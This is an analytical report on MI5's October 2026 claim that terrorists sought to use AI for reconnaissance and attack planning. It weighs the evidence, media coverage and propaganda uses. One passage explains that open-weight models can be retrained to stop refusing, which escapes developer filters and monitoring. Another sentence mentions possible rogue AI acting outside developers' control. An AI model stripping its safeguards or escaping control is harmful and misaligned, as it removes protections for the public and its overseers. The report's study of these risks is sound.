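# MI5's October 2026 statement that terrorists are using AI to plan attacks

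## MI5, its annual threat update and what attack planning involves

MI5, officially the Security Service, is the United Kingdom's domestic security agency. On 13 October 2026 its director general, Sir Ken McCallum, gave his annual public speech on the threats to the country. In one sentence of the speech, he said MI5 had caught some terrorists trying to use artificial intelligence (AI) to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods. How much this matters depends on what kind of people MI5 is catching and which parts of an attack they would have found hard without AI.

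### MI5 and the police

MI5 collects intelligence inside Britain on terrorism, espionage and sabotage, while MI6 runs agents abroad and GCHQ intercepts communications. MI5's officers can follow a suspect, recruit an informant or, with a warrant, read messages, but they cannot arrest anyone. Counter Terrorism Policing, a network of specialist police units, makes the arrests and gathers the evidence for a trial. News reports sometimes confuse these roles. Anadolu Agency's *UK faces rising threat from far-right terrorism, warns MI5 chief* reports that MI5 itself had made more than 50 arrests over Iranian-linked activity. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports more accurately that operations had yielded the arrests.

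By late 2022 MI5 staff and the police were working side by side in one building, the Counter-Terrorism Operations Centre, so that the many teams on a case could stay in constant touch. McCallum described the arrangement in that year's speech (MI5, *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update*, 2022). He also said his officers have to choose which of "hundreds of fragmentary leads" to pursue.

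Some leads end in open court. In September 2026 a judge at Winchester Crown Court sentenced Mohammad Malik, a 24-year-old from Kent, to eight years in prison for sharing Islamic State beheading videos and expressing support for the group. A regional police unit led the investigation. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026) gives the charges, verdict and sentence, so anyone can check the case. Other leads never reach court. In October 2025 McCallum announced that MI5 and its partners had set up an Interventions Centre of Expertise, partly so that fewer vulnerable young people would be prosecuted in national security cases. So when the head of MI5 says his officers have caught people doing something, outsiders may not be able to look up the cases behind the statement.

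In 2022, MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, explained that he gives speeches because part of MI5's job is to inform the public it serves, while another part is to keep secrets. He added that openness helps with recruitment, and that MI5 would always keep its methods confidential. He has given an update in most years since MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021), usually in the autumn and usually at Thames House, the agency's London headquarters. The updates are first-hand accounts by someone who has access to the intelligence and also decides which parts of it to release.

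### The threat levels

CNN's report on the speech, *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), closed with McCallum's remark that an "attack is highly likely". That phrase is the official definition of a threat level that had been in force for more than five months, though it reads like a new forecast next to a headline about AI.

The British government defines five threat levels on its page *Terrorism and national emergencies*. "Low" means an attack is highly unlikely, "moderate" that it is possible but not likely, "substantial" that it is likely, "severe" that it is highly likely, and "critical" that it is highly likely in the near future. The levels have no numerical probabilities or expiry dates. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) and MI5 set the level together. JTAC is based in MI5's headquarters and draws its staff from 16 government departments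 and agencies.

The national threat level rose to severe on 30 April 2026, after an attacker stabbed two Jewish men in Golders Green, north London (Heffer, 2026, *How the UK's terror threat levels work*). McCallum said in October that extreme right-wing terrorism accounted "in significant part" for the increased threat. The level covers "all forms of terrorism", according to the police site ProtectUK. That includes anything from a stabbing to a bombing, so readers can't infer anything about AI from it.

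### Terrorism cases in 2026

Terrorism now makes up about half of MI5's operational work. The other half is what the agency calls state threats, meaning spying, sabotage, arson and violence on behalf of foreign governments, chiefly Russia, Iran and China. McCallum said in 2026 that the two missions were "pretty much of equal scale" and that the state caseload had quadrupled in a decade. Terrorism cases had not declined as state cases grew. A year earlier he had described near-record volumes of terrorism investigations in a speech that the business group Hull & Humber Chamber reposted in full as *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025).

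Few of those investigations concern plots close to being carried out. In October 2025, McCallum counted 19 late-stage attack plots disrupted since the start of 2020, or roughly three a year, against "many hundreds of developing threats" in which MI5 and the police had stepped in sooner. Earlier counts began in 2017 and reached 37 late-stage plots by November 2022 and, according to techUK's *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024), 43 by October 2024. The different starting dates make the counts hard to compare, but both show a small number of advanced plots a year. Even a handful of late-stage plots involving AI could therefore be a large share of the total, but MI5's statement could also refer mainly to the hundreds of early cases, which are much less advanced.

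The split by ideology in both 2022 and 2024 was about three quarters Islamist and one quarter extreme right-wing. The most marked trend McCallum reported in 2026 was on the right, where he said extremist versions of anti-immigration and anti-Muslim grievance were "tipping into terrorist intent", as quoted by Anadolu Agency. He mentioned foiled attacks on Muslim places of worship and on venues linked to immigration and asylum, according to Stanisland Magazine's *MI5’s Latest Warning Raises Concern of Far-Right Attacks* (2026).

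One in five of the 232 terrorism arrests that McCallum cited in 2025 were of children under 17. In 2026 he said that an investigation of a radicalised 13-year-old in Britain had produced information that helped a foreign partner stop a lethal attack in its own country. He attributed the youth of right-wing suspects to the internet. Farah Pandith, an extremism specialist at an American think tank, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026) that he understated the part that social media algorithms play in drawing young people towards violence.

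They also tend to act alone or nearly so. McCallum said in 2025 that MI5's teams mostly investigate individuals and small groups, rather than the larger networks of the past. In 2022 he said such cases were difficult because people who radicalise themselves often tell nobody what they intend and can move quickly from intent to violence, sometimes on impulse. Much of the caseload at the time consisted of such people seeking to carry out what he called low-sophistication attacks. He said low sophistication did not mean low impact, and gave the 2021 murder of the MP Sir David Amess as an example.

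Unlike a member of an organised cell, a teenager acting alone has no one more experienced to ask, so a chatbot that answers questions at any hour might fill a real gap. But a stabbing takes almost no technical knowledge, so a chatbot can add little for someone who plans to attack a nearby stranger with a kitchen knife.

### The stages of an attack

In this report, a chatbot is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, to answer questions in ordinary language. Examples are ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Whether a chatbot could help a terrorist depends heavily on which stage of planning the person has reached.

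1. Intent. Someone comes to want to commit violence, often through propaganda, online contacts or a private grievance. A chatbot could reinforce the grievance by agreeing with it over many conversations.
2. Target choice. The person settles on whom or what to attack. A chatbot could suggest possibilities or help the person weigh one against another.
3. Reconnaissance. The person gathers information about the possible target, such as its layout, routines and security. A chatbot could collect and summarise what is already public.
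4. Weapon. The person buys, steals or makes one. A chatbot could explain technical material that a beginner would not follow unaided.
5. Execution. The person carries out the attack. A chatbot could have advised on tactics beforehand, though at this point other kinds of AI may matter more, above all in an AI-enabled drone, an unmanned aircraft in which software does some of the navigating or target recognition that a pilot would otherwise do.
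6. Publicity. The attacker or a group claims the act and tries to spread it. A chatbot could draft or translate the text, and related tools can make pictures and video: after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert venue, Islamic State supporters circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter.

Real cases do not keep to this order. McCallum said in 2022 that right-wing extremists often sought weapons for their own sake, well before they had a specific target, and that this forced MI5 to intervene early. Someone who acts on impulse may skip reconnaissance.

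From here on, "attack planning" means the work before an attack: choosing the target, gathering information on it, obtaining weapons and deciding how to act. "Attack methodology" is narrower and covers how the attack is carried out, including the weapon and the tactics. Propaganda belongs to the first and last stages. It is easily confused with planning because extremists post their propaganda in public and hide their planning, which leaves researchers with far more propaganda to count. A thousand AI-made posters would be good evidence that a movement's supporters use image generators, but hardly any evidence that one of them has used a chatbot to study a building.

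### Uplift, safeguards and open-weight models

A terrorist may use AI without being helped by it. Researchers use the word "uplift" for what a person can do with AI beyond what the same person could do with a search engine, books and other people. McCallum used the word in 2026, when he worried that relatively unsophisticated actors might get a "capability uplift" if governments failed to put effective guardrails around the technology.

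Uplift is measured against what a person could have done without the AI. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for something that was on the first page of any web search. He has used AI, and police may later find the conversation on his phone and a prosecutor may read it to a jury, but his uplift is close to zero. He may have saved some time, which could matter if it carries him past the point where he would have lost interest. He may also have received a confident wrong answer and be worse off. The same reply would also give a trained chemist and a 15-year-old very different amounts of uplift.

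Safeguards are the training, filters and account monitoring meant to stop a chatbot from helping with harm. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining dangerous requests. Filters are separate programs that scan the user's question or the model's answer and can block it. The company also monitors accounts for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations, and can close the account or alert the police.

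These work best when the request itself looks dangerous, as a question about making a weapon often does. Many questions that would help with reconnaissance do not look dangerous, because tourists, journalists, delivery drivers and architecture students ask them too, and a model that refused them all would be useless. Monitoring probably has a better chance of detecting that kind of planning, since a series of innocent questions can look quite different when someone reads them together.

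All of this assumes that the company runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training, then run the model privately and alter it. A user with some skill can train it further until it stops refusing requests. The developer's filters do not apply unless the user installs them, and the developer has no account to watch or close. Running a capable model at home takes suitable hardware and some competence, which a given teenager may lack. Still, the availability of these models limits what safeguards at the large companies can achieve, however good those safeguards become.

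### Kinds of evidence

McCallum's sentence is one piece of evidence among several, and the others come from people with access to different information. Official assessments, including his, show what agencies with access to secret intelligence believe, though outsiders can seldom test them. Researchers who monitor extremist channels can show what supporters publish and recommend to one another, which may be very different from what any of them does. AI companies can read users' conversations, and their reports on banned accounts show what some users asked for, but the companies choose which cases to publish.

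Police and court records come closest to answering the question. They can link a person's chatbot queries to a specific plot, sometimes with dates that show whether the person used the chatbot before or after deciding to attack. But they cover only people whom the authorities identified, and prosecutors don't need to prove that the AI made a difference. Interviews with former fighters can show how an armed group uses the technology in the field abroad, but the samples are small and memories are fallible.

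Researchers test chatbots for this risk in two ways. The simpler is to give a model harmful requests and count how often it complies, which measures its safeguards. The more demanding is to set two groups of people the same task, one with a chatbot and the other with only the internet, and compare the results. Only the second method directly measures uplift, meaning how much the chatbot improves people's performance, but its participants are volunteers who have no intention of hurting anyone.

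## What McCallum said on 13 October 2026

McCallum gave the speech at Thames House and then took questions from journalists. MI5 published the text on its website. Much of the speech was about Russia, Iran and China. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes him as saying that a "new era" for national security required "a new response". He also gave several warnings about AI, and one sentence was about how terrorists are already using it.

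### The sentence on terrorists and AI

*MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) quotes McCallum as saying that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methodologies". *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* (Adler, 2026) reports that he went on to mention "AI-enabled drones adding a new twist". Almost every phrase in these quotations can be read in more than one way.

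MI5 has no power of arrest, so "caught" can only mean that its officers found out what these people were doing. They may have watched the planning as it happened, or the police may have seized a phone and read the conversations afterwards. Because McCallum was describing people whom MI5 detected, they are much less likely to include someone who ran an open-weight model at home, told nobody and left no record with any company. He used the plural, so he meant at least two people. He gave no starting date, and since he had already raised terrorist use of AI in his October 2025 speech, some of the cases could be more than a year old.

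"Seeking to exploit" describes an attempt, which could be anything from typing one question into a chatbot and getting a refusal to spending weeks refining a plan with a chatbot's help. "AI" could refer to translation programs, image tools or drone software as well as the chatbots most readers probably picture. McCallum used "improve" to describe what these people wanted, and didn't say that they achieved it.

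McCallum's mention of "reconnaissance" means he was describing attack planning and not just propaganda, since people who gather information about a possible target have at least begun to think about where or whom to attack. "Attack methodologies" could cover anything from asking how past attackers behaved to asking for technical help with a weapon. He didn't say whether the same people wanted help with both reconnaissance and methodologies.

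McCallum was vaguest about drones. He called AI-enabled drones "a new twist" but did not say that any terrorist in Britain had used one or tried to. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) includes drones in a summary of what terrorists are attempting, while Reuters reports only that they added a new challenge. McCallum mentioned one specific drone plot, an attempt to destroy a cargo plane in Germany, but CNN reports it as one of his examples of Russian hybrid warfare.

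To show that AI had helped a terrorist plot, MI5 would have to establish several further facts:

1. The program answered the request instead of refusing it.
2. The answer was correct and relevant.
3. The person could not have found the same thing as easily elsewhere.
4. The person acted on it.
5. The plot got further, or would have done more harm, as a result.

McCallum claimed none of these. He didn't deny them either, and MI5 may hold cases in which all five are true. But his sentence is about attempts, and we would expect MI5 to find those even if chatbots gave terrorists no uplift. Chatbots are in everyday use, especially among young people, who make up a growing part of MI5's caseload. Some of them will ask a chatbot about whatever is on their minds, including violence, just as earlier suspects used search engines.

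### His other remarks on AI

Some of the AI dangers McCallum warned about are closer than others. The table sorts his warnings by status, based on accounts by Constantin, CNN and Reuters.

| Subject | Status | What McCallum said |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Happening now | AI is "supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders |
| Terrorist attack planning | Attempts happening now | MI5 has caught terrorists trying to exploit AI |
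| Tailored propaganda | Possible now | AI can produce material aimed at a particular person |
| Help for less skilled attackers | Possible if governments fail to set effective guardrails | "Comparatively low sophistication actors" may gain capability |
| Bioweapons | Not yet seen | AI could "change the stakes" on existing or new weapons |

Constantin describes propaganda as something AI can produce, while Reuters' wording implies that AI is already producing it. There is little doubt that AI has this ability. Farah Pandith, the extremism specialist who reviewed the speech for the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that any militant group with internet access can now make highly personalised content.

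McCallum's greatest worry about the misuse of AI was bioweapons. Reuters reports that he meant terrorists developing such weapons or even creating new pathogens. He said this had not happened. His warning is about what someone might do with a future model, so it is not evidence about the people MI5 has already caught.

CNN quotes McCallum as saying that "comparatively low sophistication actors" may get a "capability uplift". This is closer to the cases MI5 mostly sees, but it is a forecast of what may happen if governments fail to set guardrails, and "actors" need not mean terrorists. Elsewhere in the speech he described Russia and Iran paying criminals to act for them, and AI advice could help a hired arsonist as much as a lone extremist.

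The forecast still matters for terrorism because people planning simple attacks already make up much of MI5's caseload. With AI's help, some of them could move on to kinds of attack that used to require training or an experienced accomplice, which would be more dangerous than slightly better versions of the same simple attacks. Whether AI helps beginners most is disputed, at least for bioweapons. The biosecurity researcher Filippa Lentzos, whom Constantin quotes, thinks AI mainly amplifies expertise people already have.

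McCallum also called AI a risk in itself, apart from how people use it. He said people have never before had to face "an actor which is smarter than we are". On the same day, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a committee of MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light. Both statements, which Constantin covers in one article, concern AI systems acting outside their developers' control, a separate problem from terrorists asking a chatbot for help.

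### What he left out

McCallum did not give the number of cases, the ideology of the people involved, the tools they used, the dates or the outcomes. MI5 has good reasons to withhold some of this, because publishing details of a case heading for trial could prejudice the jury, which in England can be contempt of court. He was similarly cautious in the speech about a suspected Iranian-directed plot against RAF Fairford, an airbase used by American forces. Police had arrested several men and released them on bail. McCallum called the incident "not unique" but, CNN reports, refused to say more while investigations continued.

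MI5 also has to protect its methods. It might have learned of a suspect's chatbot use from an informant, an intercepted message, a seized phone or a report by an AI company, and even a brief account of the case could reveal which. If MI5 named the chatbot, other extremists would learn either that the authorities can see what people do on that service or that someone like them had thought it worth trying.

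Secrecy is a weaker explanation for why he gave no figures. In the same speech he gave a number for the Iran-linked arrests, described how fast the state-threat caseload had grown, and disclosed the ideology of a 13-year-old whom MI5 had investigated. A rounded number of AI cases would probably have revealed no more than these facts did. MI5 may have no useful number to give. AI is built into search engines and phones, so officers would first have to decide what counts as a terrorist using AI, and a loose definition could include most of their suspects.

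Because of these omissions, readers can't judge the scale, since his sentence would fit two cases or 200. Without dates, outsiders can't tell whether the number is rising. They also don't know which tools were used, so they can't tell whether these people got past a large company's safeguards, met refusals, or used an open-weight model with no working safeguards. The missing outcomes matter most for checking the claim, because a conviction would lead to a court record, while an abandoned investigation might leave nothing public. McCallum did describe the ideological mix of terrorism in general, and Anadolu Agency reports his remark that al-Qaeda and Islamic State "continue to direct and inspire attacks". But he didn't connect any of this to the AI cases, so assigning them to Islamists or to the extreme right would be a guess.

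### How news outlets reported it

Several outlets kept the point that terrorists are attempting to use AI. A subheading in Constantin's article says they are "already trying to use AI". In *Глава британской MI5 заявил о росте угроз безопасности из-за ИИ*, a report for the Russian state news site Vesti, Шафирко (2026) also wrote of "attempts" by terrorists.

Other reports went further than McCallum. The summary of another Russian report, Life.ru's *От кибератак до биологического оружия* ("From cyberattacks to biological weapons", 2026), begins with the unqualified statement that terrorists "already use" AI to gather information and improve their methods of attack. Khanna's article has both versions. Its body text follows McCallum, with terrorists "seeking to exploit AI", but the short description written for search engines has them "already exploiting AI for attack capabilities".

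Reuters made a subtler change, writing that MI5 had caught potential attackers "using it to try to improve" their reconnaissance and methods. In this version, the potential attackers have used AI but may not have improved anything. McCallum may well have meant this, since a person who types a question into a chatbot has used it even if the answer doesn't help. For the same reason, the "already use" versions are not exactly false, but most people who read that terrorists use a tool will assume that it works for them.

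LADbible's *MI5 Chief warns of growing terror AI threat* (2026) correctly described terrorists as "caught trying to exploit AI" in its summary, but the word "growing" in the headline implies a trend for which McCallum gave no figures. CNN's headline described AI as supercharging "rising threats" as a whole, but according to Reuters, McCallum applied the word "supercharging" to the cybersecurity contest, in which AI also helps the defenders.

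CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) instead took its headline from a danger that has not yet appeared. Anadolu Agency led with far-right terrorism and mentioned AI beneath the headline only as something extremist groups might use to develop bioweapons. Depending on the outlet, a casual reader could have concluded that terrorists were already benefiting from AI or that the danger lay entirely in the future.

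### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

McCallum announced the AI Threat Assessment Centre, or AITAC, in the speech. It is based at MI5 and brings in experts from three other public bodies: the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities; the National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime; and the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend the country's computer networks. AITAC will be MI5's third centre of this kind, after the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre and one for state threats.

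McCallum said its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities". Khanna reports that it will write "all-source" assessments, which draw on every kind of information available, secret or public. By referring to bluster, McCallum admitted that some claims about AI threats are exaggerated, which is striking because he was giving several such warnings himself.

The choice of staff makes sense for studying uplift. An investigator may know what a suspect asked a chatbot but not whether the answer was any good. A specialist who tests models could judge the answer but would not normally see the suspect's messages or know what he did next. With both in one team, AITAC could work through a real case and estimate whether the AI had made any difference. Constantin's account of the speech doesn't cover whether the centre will do this, or whether it will publish anything.

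When a journalist asked how AITAC would work, McCallum said it would give government "a single version of the truth", in a reply that Constantin credits to Politico Europe. Without it, departments might offer competing views. Ministers deciding on AI regulation would find an agreed assessment useful, but when the evidence is thin, it can hide disagreement among the people who wrote it. The intended reader is the government. The terrorism centre publishes a threat level, but McCallum's answer gave outsiders no reason to expect an equivalent for AI.

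### Reactions to the speech

Pandith approved of most of what McCallum said. She praised him for talking about the people harmed by attacks, for treating resilience as something everyone has to practise, and for calling for a "team of teams" that would include government, AI companies and social media platforms. She also thought he was right to emphasise AI, and wrote that initiatives such as AITAC "make sense".

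Pandith's example of the AI threat was the Islamic State news bulletin with the AI-generated presenter, which supports McCallum's warning about propaganda but not his statement about attack planning. She said the power of AI in the hands of "bad actors" was in its infancy.

Her complaints were about what draws people into extremism. Besides her point about social media algorithms, she wrote that governments still don't understand well enough how children and adolescents become radicalised. She wanted separate programmes to build resilience in different age groups. She also noted that McCallum never used the word "hate", although recorded hate crimes in England and Wales rose by 7 per cent in the year to March 2026, and religious hate crimes against Muslims by 15 per cent. If her priorities are right, the algorithms that recommend videos to teenagers may deserve as much attention as the chatbots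 they use later.

Dominic Adler, who worked alongside MI5 on and off for 20 years, wrote in the online magazine UnHerd that the speech "read like the script of a spy movie", and gave the sentence about terrorists and AI as an example. His quotation starts at "terrorists seeking to exploit AI" and leaves out "We've caught". The omission makes a statement about people MI5 had found sound like a general warning, so the comparison with a film script seems fairer than it is.

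McCallum said in the speech that in 30 years at MI5 he had received reports of "untold thousands" of threats and learned to assess them soberly, and that he was "not easy to alarm". That is a reason to think he wouldn't repeat a rumour, but it can't replace the missing details. A careful official may accurately report that terrorists have tried to use AI and still not know how much it helped them.

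Adler also argued that MI5's officers are a kind of civil servant, and that the agency has to survive in "a cutthroat public spending environment" as well as defend the state. McCallum announced a new AI centre in the same speech as his warnings about AI, so it is reasonable to suspect that MI5's need for funding influenced what he said. That would help to explain why he chose to mention these cases and why he described them so briefly. But Adler offered no evidence that the cases were invented or exaggerated, and a real threat would also be a good reason to open a centre.

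Adler also criticised McCallum for highlighting MI5's success in stopping far-right plots, arguing that most of them fail because the plotters plan them online, where the authorities can stop them early. The same may be true of people who use commercial chatbots, because they leave a written record of their intentions on a company's computers and often on their own phones. If so, the terrorists MI5 has caught using AI may disproportionately be the careless ones, and their attempts may be a poor guide to what a more cautious person could do.

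## Earlier official assessments of terrorist use of AI

McCallum had made much the same claim in October 2025, when he said that "would-be terrorists" were already trying to use AI for "their propaganda, their weapons research, their target reconnaissance", according to the full text that Hull & Humber Chamber reposted. Other officials had been talking about terrorist interest in AI since at least 2023, though some of the details in the October 2026 statement were new.

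### McCallum's speeches from 2020 to 2024

In his first years as director general, McCallum talked about AI as a tool for MI5. He had worked partly on new technology and AI since 2018, and at his first press briefing, in October 2020, he explained how AI could help investigators. BBC's *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats* (2020) reports that after arresting a suspect, the police may have to search several devices holding terabytes of data, and they can hold the person for only 14 days. AI could find a photograph of a gun far faster than a human. It could also translate long texts and save officers from watching hours of covert camera footage in which nothing happens. McCallum also said that technology is often a tool for terrorism, according to HSToday, an American security news site, but he didn't single out AI.

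McCallum didn't mention AI in a July 2021 speech that MI5 published in full. He was worried then about end-to-end encryption, which stops anyone but the sender and the recipient from reading a message. In a November 2022 speech he mentioned a partnership with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, but MI5's text describes it only as a way to analyse data better. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Hardly any members of the public had used a capable chatbot before then, so it isn't surprising that he didn't mention terrorists using one.

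In October 2023, the heads of the Five Eyes intelligence agencies, from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, made their first joint public appearance at a summit in California. Counter Terror Business' *MI5 chief warns of emerging AI threat at Five Eyes Summit* quotes MI5's chief, Ken McCallum, as saying that the risks of AI included "enabling terrorism and the spread of dangerous knowledge". He gave no example. Most of his quoted remarks on AI were about how hostile groups might use deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, audio or video, to influence public opinion.

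Christopher Wray, then the director of the FBI, went further at the same summit, saying "we've seen people" using AI to look for bomb-making instructions and to disguise those searches. He didn't say how many people, whether they were terrorists or whether they got useful answers. Still, he was claiming to have observed attack-related use of AI three years before McCallum's 2026 speech.

McCallum's next annual speech, *Director General Ken McCallum gives latest threat update* (2024), mentions AI in only one sentence, about how MI5 uses it to find threats in large amounts of information. This is surprising because ChatGPT had been available for nearly two years. McCallum also could have raised terrorists' use of AI when he described a man from Coventry whom a court had jailed for life for designing a 3D-printed armed drone for Islamic State. MI5 may not yet have seen enough terrorist use of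 AI to mention it, or the speech may simply have had too much else to cover. The first explanation would mean that MI5 found most of its cases after October 2024, but the omission is weak evidence for that.

### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The 2025 sentence, like the 2026 one, described attempts and gave no numbers or examples. Both mentioned reconnaissance. "Weapons research" in 2025 seems to have become "attack methodologies" in 2026, which also covers tactics. MI5 may have seen people ask chatbots about tactics in the meantime, or a speechwriter may just have changed the wording.

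In 2025 he put propaganda first in his list of things would-be terrorists wanted from AI. In 2026 he discussed it separately, as Reuters' summary shows, and his sentence about terrorists covered only attack planning.

The most important new word in McCallum's 2026 statement was "caught", which made the claim stronger because he was talking about people MI5 had found. His 2025 sentence was a general statement about what would-be terrorists do, and he could have based it on reports from foreign agencies, AI companies or academics.

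McCallum said in 2025 that his teams were using AI to search large volumes of suspects' messages for a single incriminating phrase, and to pick out the one image with a gun in it. As MI5 gets better at searching, it will probably find more chatbot conversations even if suspects behave as before, so the October 2026 statement doesn't necessarily mean that more terrorists were using AI.

Drones and bioweapons were also new in the 2026 statement. In 2025 McCallum mentioned drones only as a subject on which MI5's protective security arm could advise businesses, and he didn't mention bioweapons. Most of what he said about AI risk that year concerned future autonomous systems that might escape human control. He said there was a risk of hype and that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". CNN (2025) reported this caution alongside his sentence on terrorists.

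### Assessments from other bodies

Jonathan Hall, a barrister, is Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation. The government appoints the reviewer to report on how terrorism law is working, and he can see secret material without belonging to any of the agencies that produce it. His report *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, published in July 2025, deals with generative AI, which produces text, pictures and other material. Much of his concern was about radicalisation, particularly the possibility that a chatbot could encourage someone towards violence. He recommended that the government consider a new offence covering computer programs designed to stir up hatred.

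Hall's job gives him good reason to discuss things that may never happen, because it is better to find a gap in the law before someone uses it. His attention to a danger is therefore weak evidence that it is common.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, reports each year on terrorism in the member states. Its 2025 report, which covers 2024, describes extremists using generative AI to make propaganda. This is an observed use of AI, but it is not attack planning.

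The US Department of Homeland Security also gave an example of propaganda in its January 2025 report, *Impacts of Adversarial Generative AI on Homeland Security*. It cited the Islamic State news bulletin with the AI-generated presenter, which the Council on Foreign Relations says was part of an AI-generated programme called News Harvest. Researchers can examine that video and judge whether AI made it, but nobody outside government can examine a conversation on a suspect's phone that MI5 has never described.

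The table puts these assessments in order. "Attempted" means that the speaker reported people trying to use AI, without saying whether it helped.

| Date | Who | Terrorist use of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | McCallum | None mentioned | None |
| October 2023 | McCallum | Terrorism in general, spread of dangerous knowledge | Future risk |
| October 2023 | Wray | Searching for bomb-making instructions | Observed, but he didn't call the people terrorists; no case given |
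| October 2024 | McCallum | None mentioned | None |
| January 2025 | US Homeland Security | Propaganda | Observed, with a public example |
| 2025 | Europol | Propaganda | Observed |
| July 2025 | Hall | Radicalisation by chatbots | Mainly future risk |
| October 2025 | McCallum | Propaganda, weapons research, reconnaissance | Attempted, no case given |
| October 2026 | McCallum | Reconnaissance, attack methodology | Attempted and caught, no case given |

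The public example in the table is of propaganda. The heads of two agencies made the claims about attack planning publicly, without giving cases. Terrorists hide their planning, so the lack of public cases doesn't mean they mostly use AI for propaganda.

### What officials can see

MI5 has information that nobody else has. In 2020 McCallum told journalists that his officers spend their time planting microphones in attics under warrant and meeting covert informants. If a teenager asked a chatbot about a possible target and the authorities stepped in early, the public might hear of it only through an official statement.

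Officers are also better placed than outsiders to judge how serious a suspect is. McCallum said in 2021 that MI5 works from fragments of information, and that most are misleading, exaggerated or about plans that will never come to anything. In 2024 he said that "talk is cheap" in the dark corners of the internet. A question typed into a chatbot is another such fragment. A researcher who saw only the question would struggle to tell a plotter from a bored teenager, but an investigator may also know who the person has been talking to and what they have bought.

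A few people outside MI5 can examine the evidence behind its public statements. In the 2021 speech McCallum mentioned scrutiny by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee and by the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance. He and the police also brief the Home Secretary every week on the most immediate threats to life. Inventing cases would therefore be a large risk for him, but these checks are much less likely to catch a true statement that gives listeners an exaggerated impression.

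### Why official statements are weak evidence

Outsiders have to rely on MI5's account, and MI5 has given false accounts before. McCallum acknowledged in October 2025 that the courts had "justly criticised" the agency after it gave false evidence in a case about one of its informants. This came out because a BBC journalist had his own record of what MI5 had told him. No outsider is known to have a similar record of the AI cases. This is no reason to think McCallum's statement about terrorists and AI is false, but MI5 could also get facts wrong in a speech, where nobody cross-examines the speaker.

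McCallum has given checkable examples when he had them. In 2021 he supported a warning about right-wing extremists' interest in weapons with the case of Dean Morrice, whom a court had just sentenced to 18 years in prison. Morrice had explosives and was trying to make a gun with a 3D printer. In 2024 McCallum cited the Coventry drone designer, but he gave no such example for AI in 2025 or 2026. Terrorism cases can take a long time to reach a verdict, so the lack of an example isn't very suspicious yet. It would be more suspicious if he were still making the claim in a few years and couldn't point to a conviction.

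Agreement between agencies is also weaker evidence than it appears. MI5 regularly exchanges information with the FBI, its European counterparts and the rest of the Five Eyes, as the BBC reported in 2020. In 2024 McCallum announced that counter-terrorism agencies from the Five Eyes countries were working with British agencies in the British joint operations centre in London. Europol relies heavily on what national authorities send it, and the United Nations team that monitors Islamic State and al-Qaeda also relies on information from governments. A single case could therefore appear in several official assessments, with the details removed each time, and look like several cases. Wray and McCallum may have been describing different people or the same few, and readers cannot tell which from their public remarks.

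In his 2021 speech, McCallum made a "public plea" to technology companies to make sure they could hand over a suspect's messages when presented with a warrant. He argued for this again in 2024. MI5 would presumably like access to chatbot conversations as well, and public concern about terrorists using AI would help it make the case.

That is a reason to treat his wording with caution, but his earlier speeches make it hard to believe that he was simply looking for something alarming to say about AI. He didn't mention terrorist use of it in October 2024, when chatbots were already famous and he was asking for the same access to messages, and he gave it only one sentence when he raised it a year later.

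## Online monitoring: propaganda, advice among extremists and company account bans

Outsiders can't examine the cases behind McCallum's statement, but they can join extremist channels and record what people post. Researchers who do this have learned a great deal about AI propaganda and much less about the use of AI to plan attacks. AI companies, which can read their users' conversations, have published little about terrorists.

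### The News Harvest videos

Islamic State supporters released the bulletin with the AI-generated newsreader in March 2024, four days after the attack on the Moscow concert hall. It lasts 92 seconds, according to The Washington Post's *These ISIS news anchors are AI fakes. Their propaganda is real* (2024), and the newsreader presents the attack as a normal part of a war. More videos in the series, News Harvest, followed almost every week. The newspaper got its material from SITE Intelligence Group, which tracks extremists online.

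Borgonovo (2024), in *AI-Powered Jihadist News Broadcasts*, found that one user posted the first video on a server that Islamic State runs with the chat program Rocket.Chat. By 1 May the same user had posted five. Supporters had made AI propaganda before, but Borgonovo knew of none inside the group's own private channels. The series later appeared in a US government paper, but it seems to have begun as one supporter's project.

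AI did not obviously make the videos better propaganda. Borgonovo told RNZ (2024) that one supporter's AI video was "quite good for an AI product" but average in its violence and message. He thought it mattered more as a sign that supporters could increase production.

Some supporters objected to AI newsreaders on religious grounds. According to the Centre for Information Resilience's *ISKP*, they argued that Islam forbids animated humans and that AI voices were unacceptable because developers had trained the software on unbelievers' voices. They urged one producer to read the news aloud over a picture of the group's flag instead, but the producer kept posting AI newscasts.

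Translation has attracted less attention, although it may be more useful to these groups. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes an Islamic State supporter who used an open-source AI tool to spread propaganda in English. In Asia Times, the terrorism researcher Sara Harmouch cites a July 2025 United Nations report saying that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, was using AI to translate its messages into several languages. Islamic State already had volunteer translators, so AI probably saves time rather than adding a new ability. Nobody has a good count of AI translations, because a competent one looks much like a human's and supporters often don't say they used a chatbot.

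### Counts from 2025 and 2026

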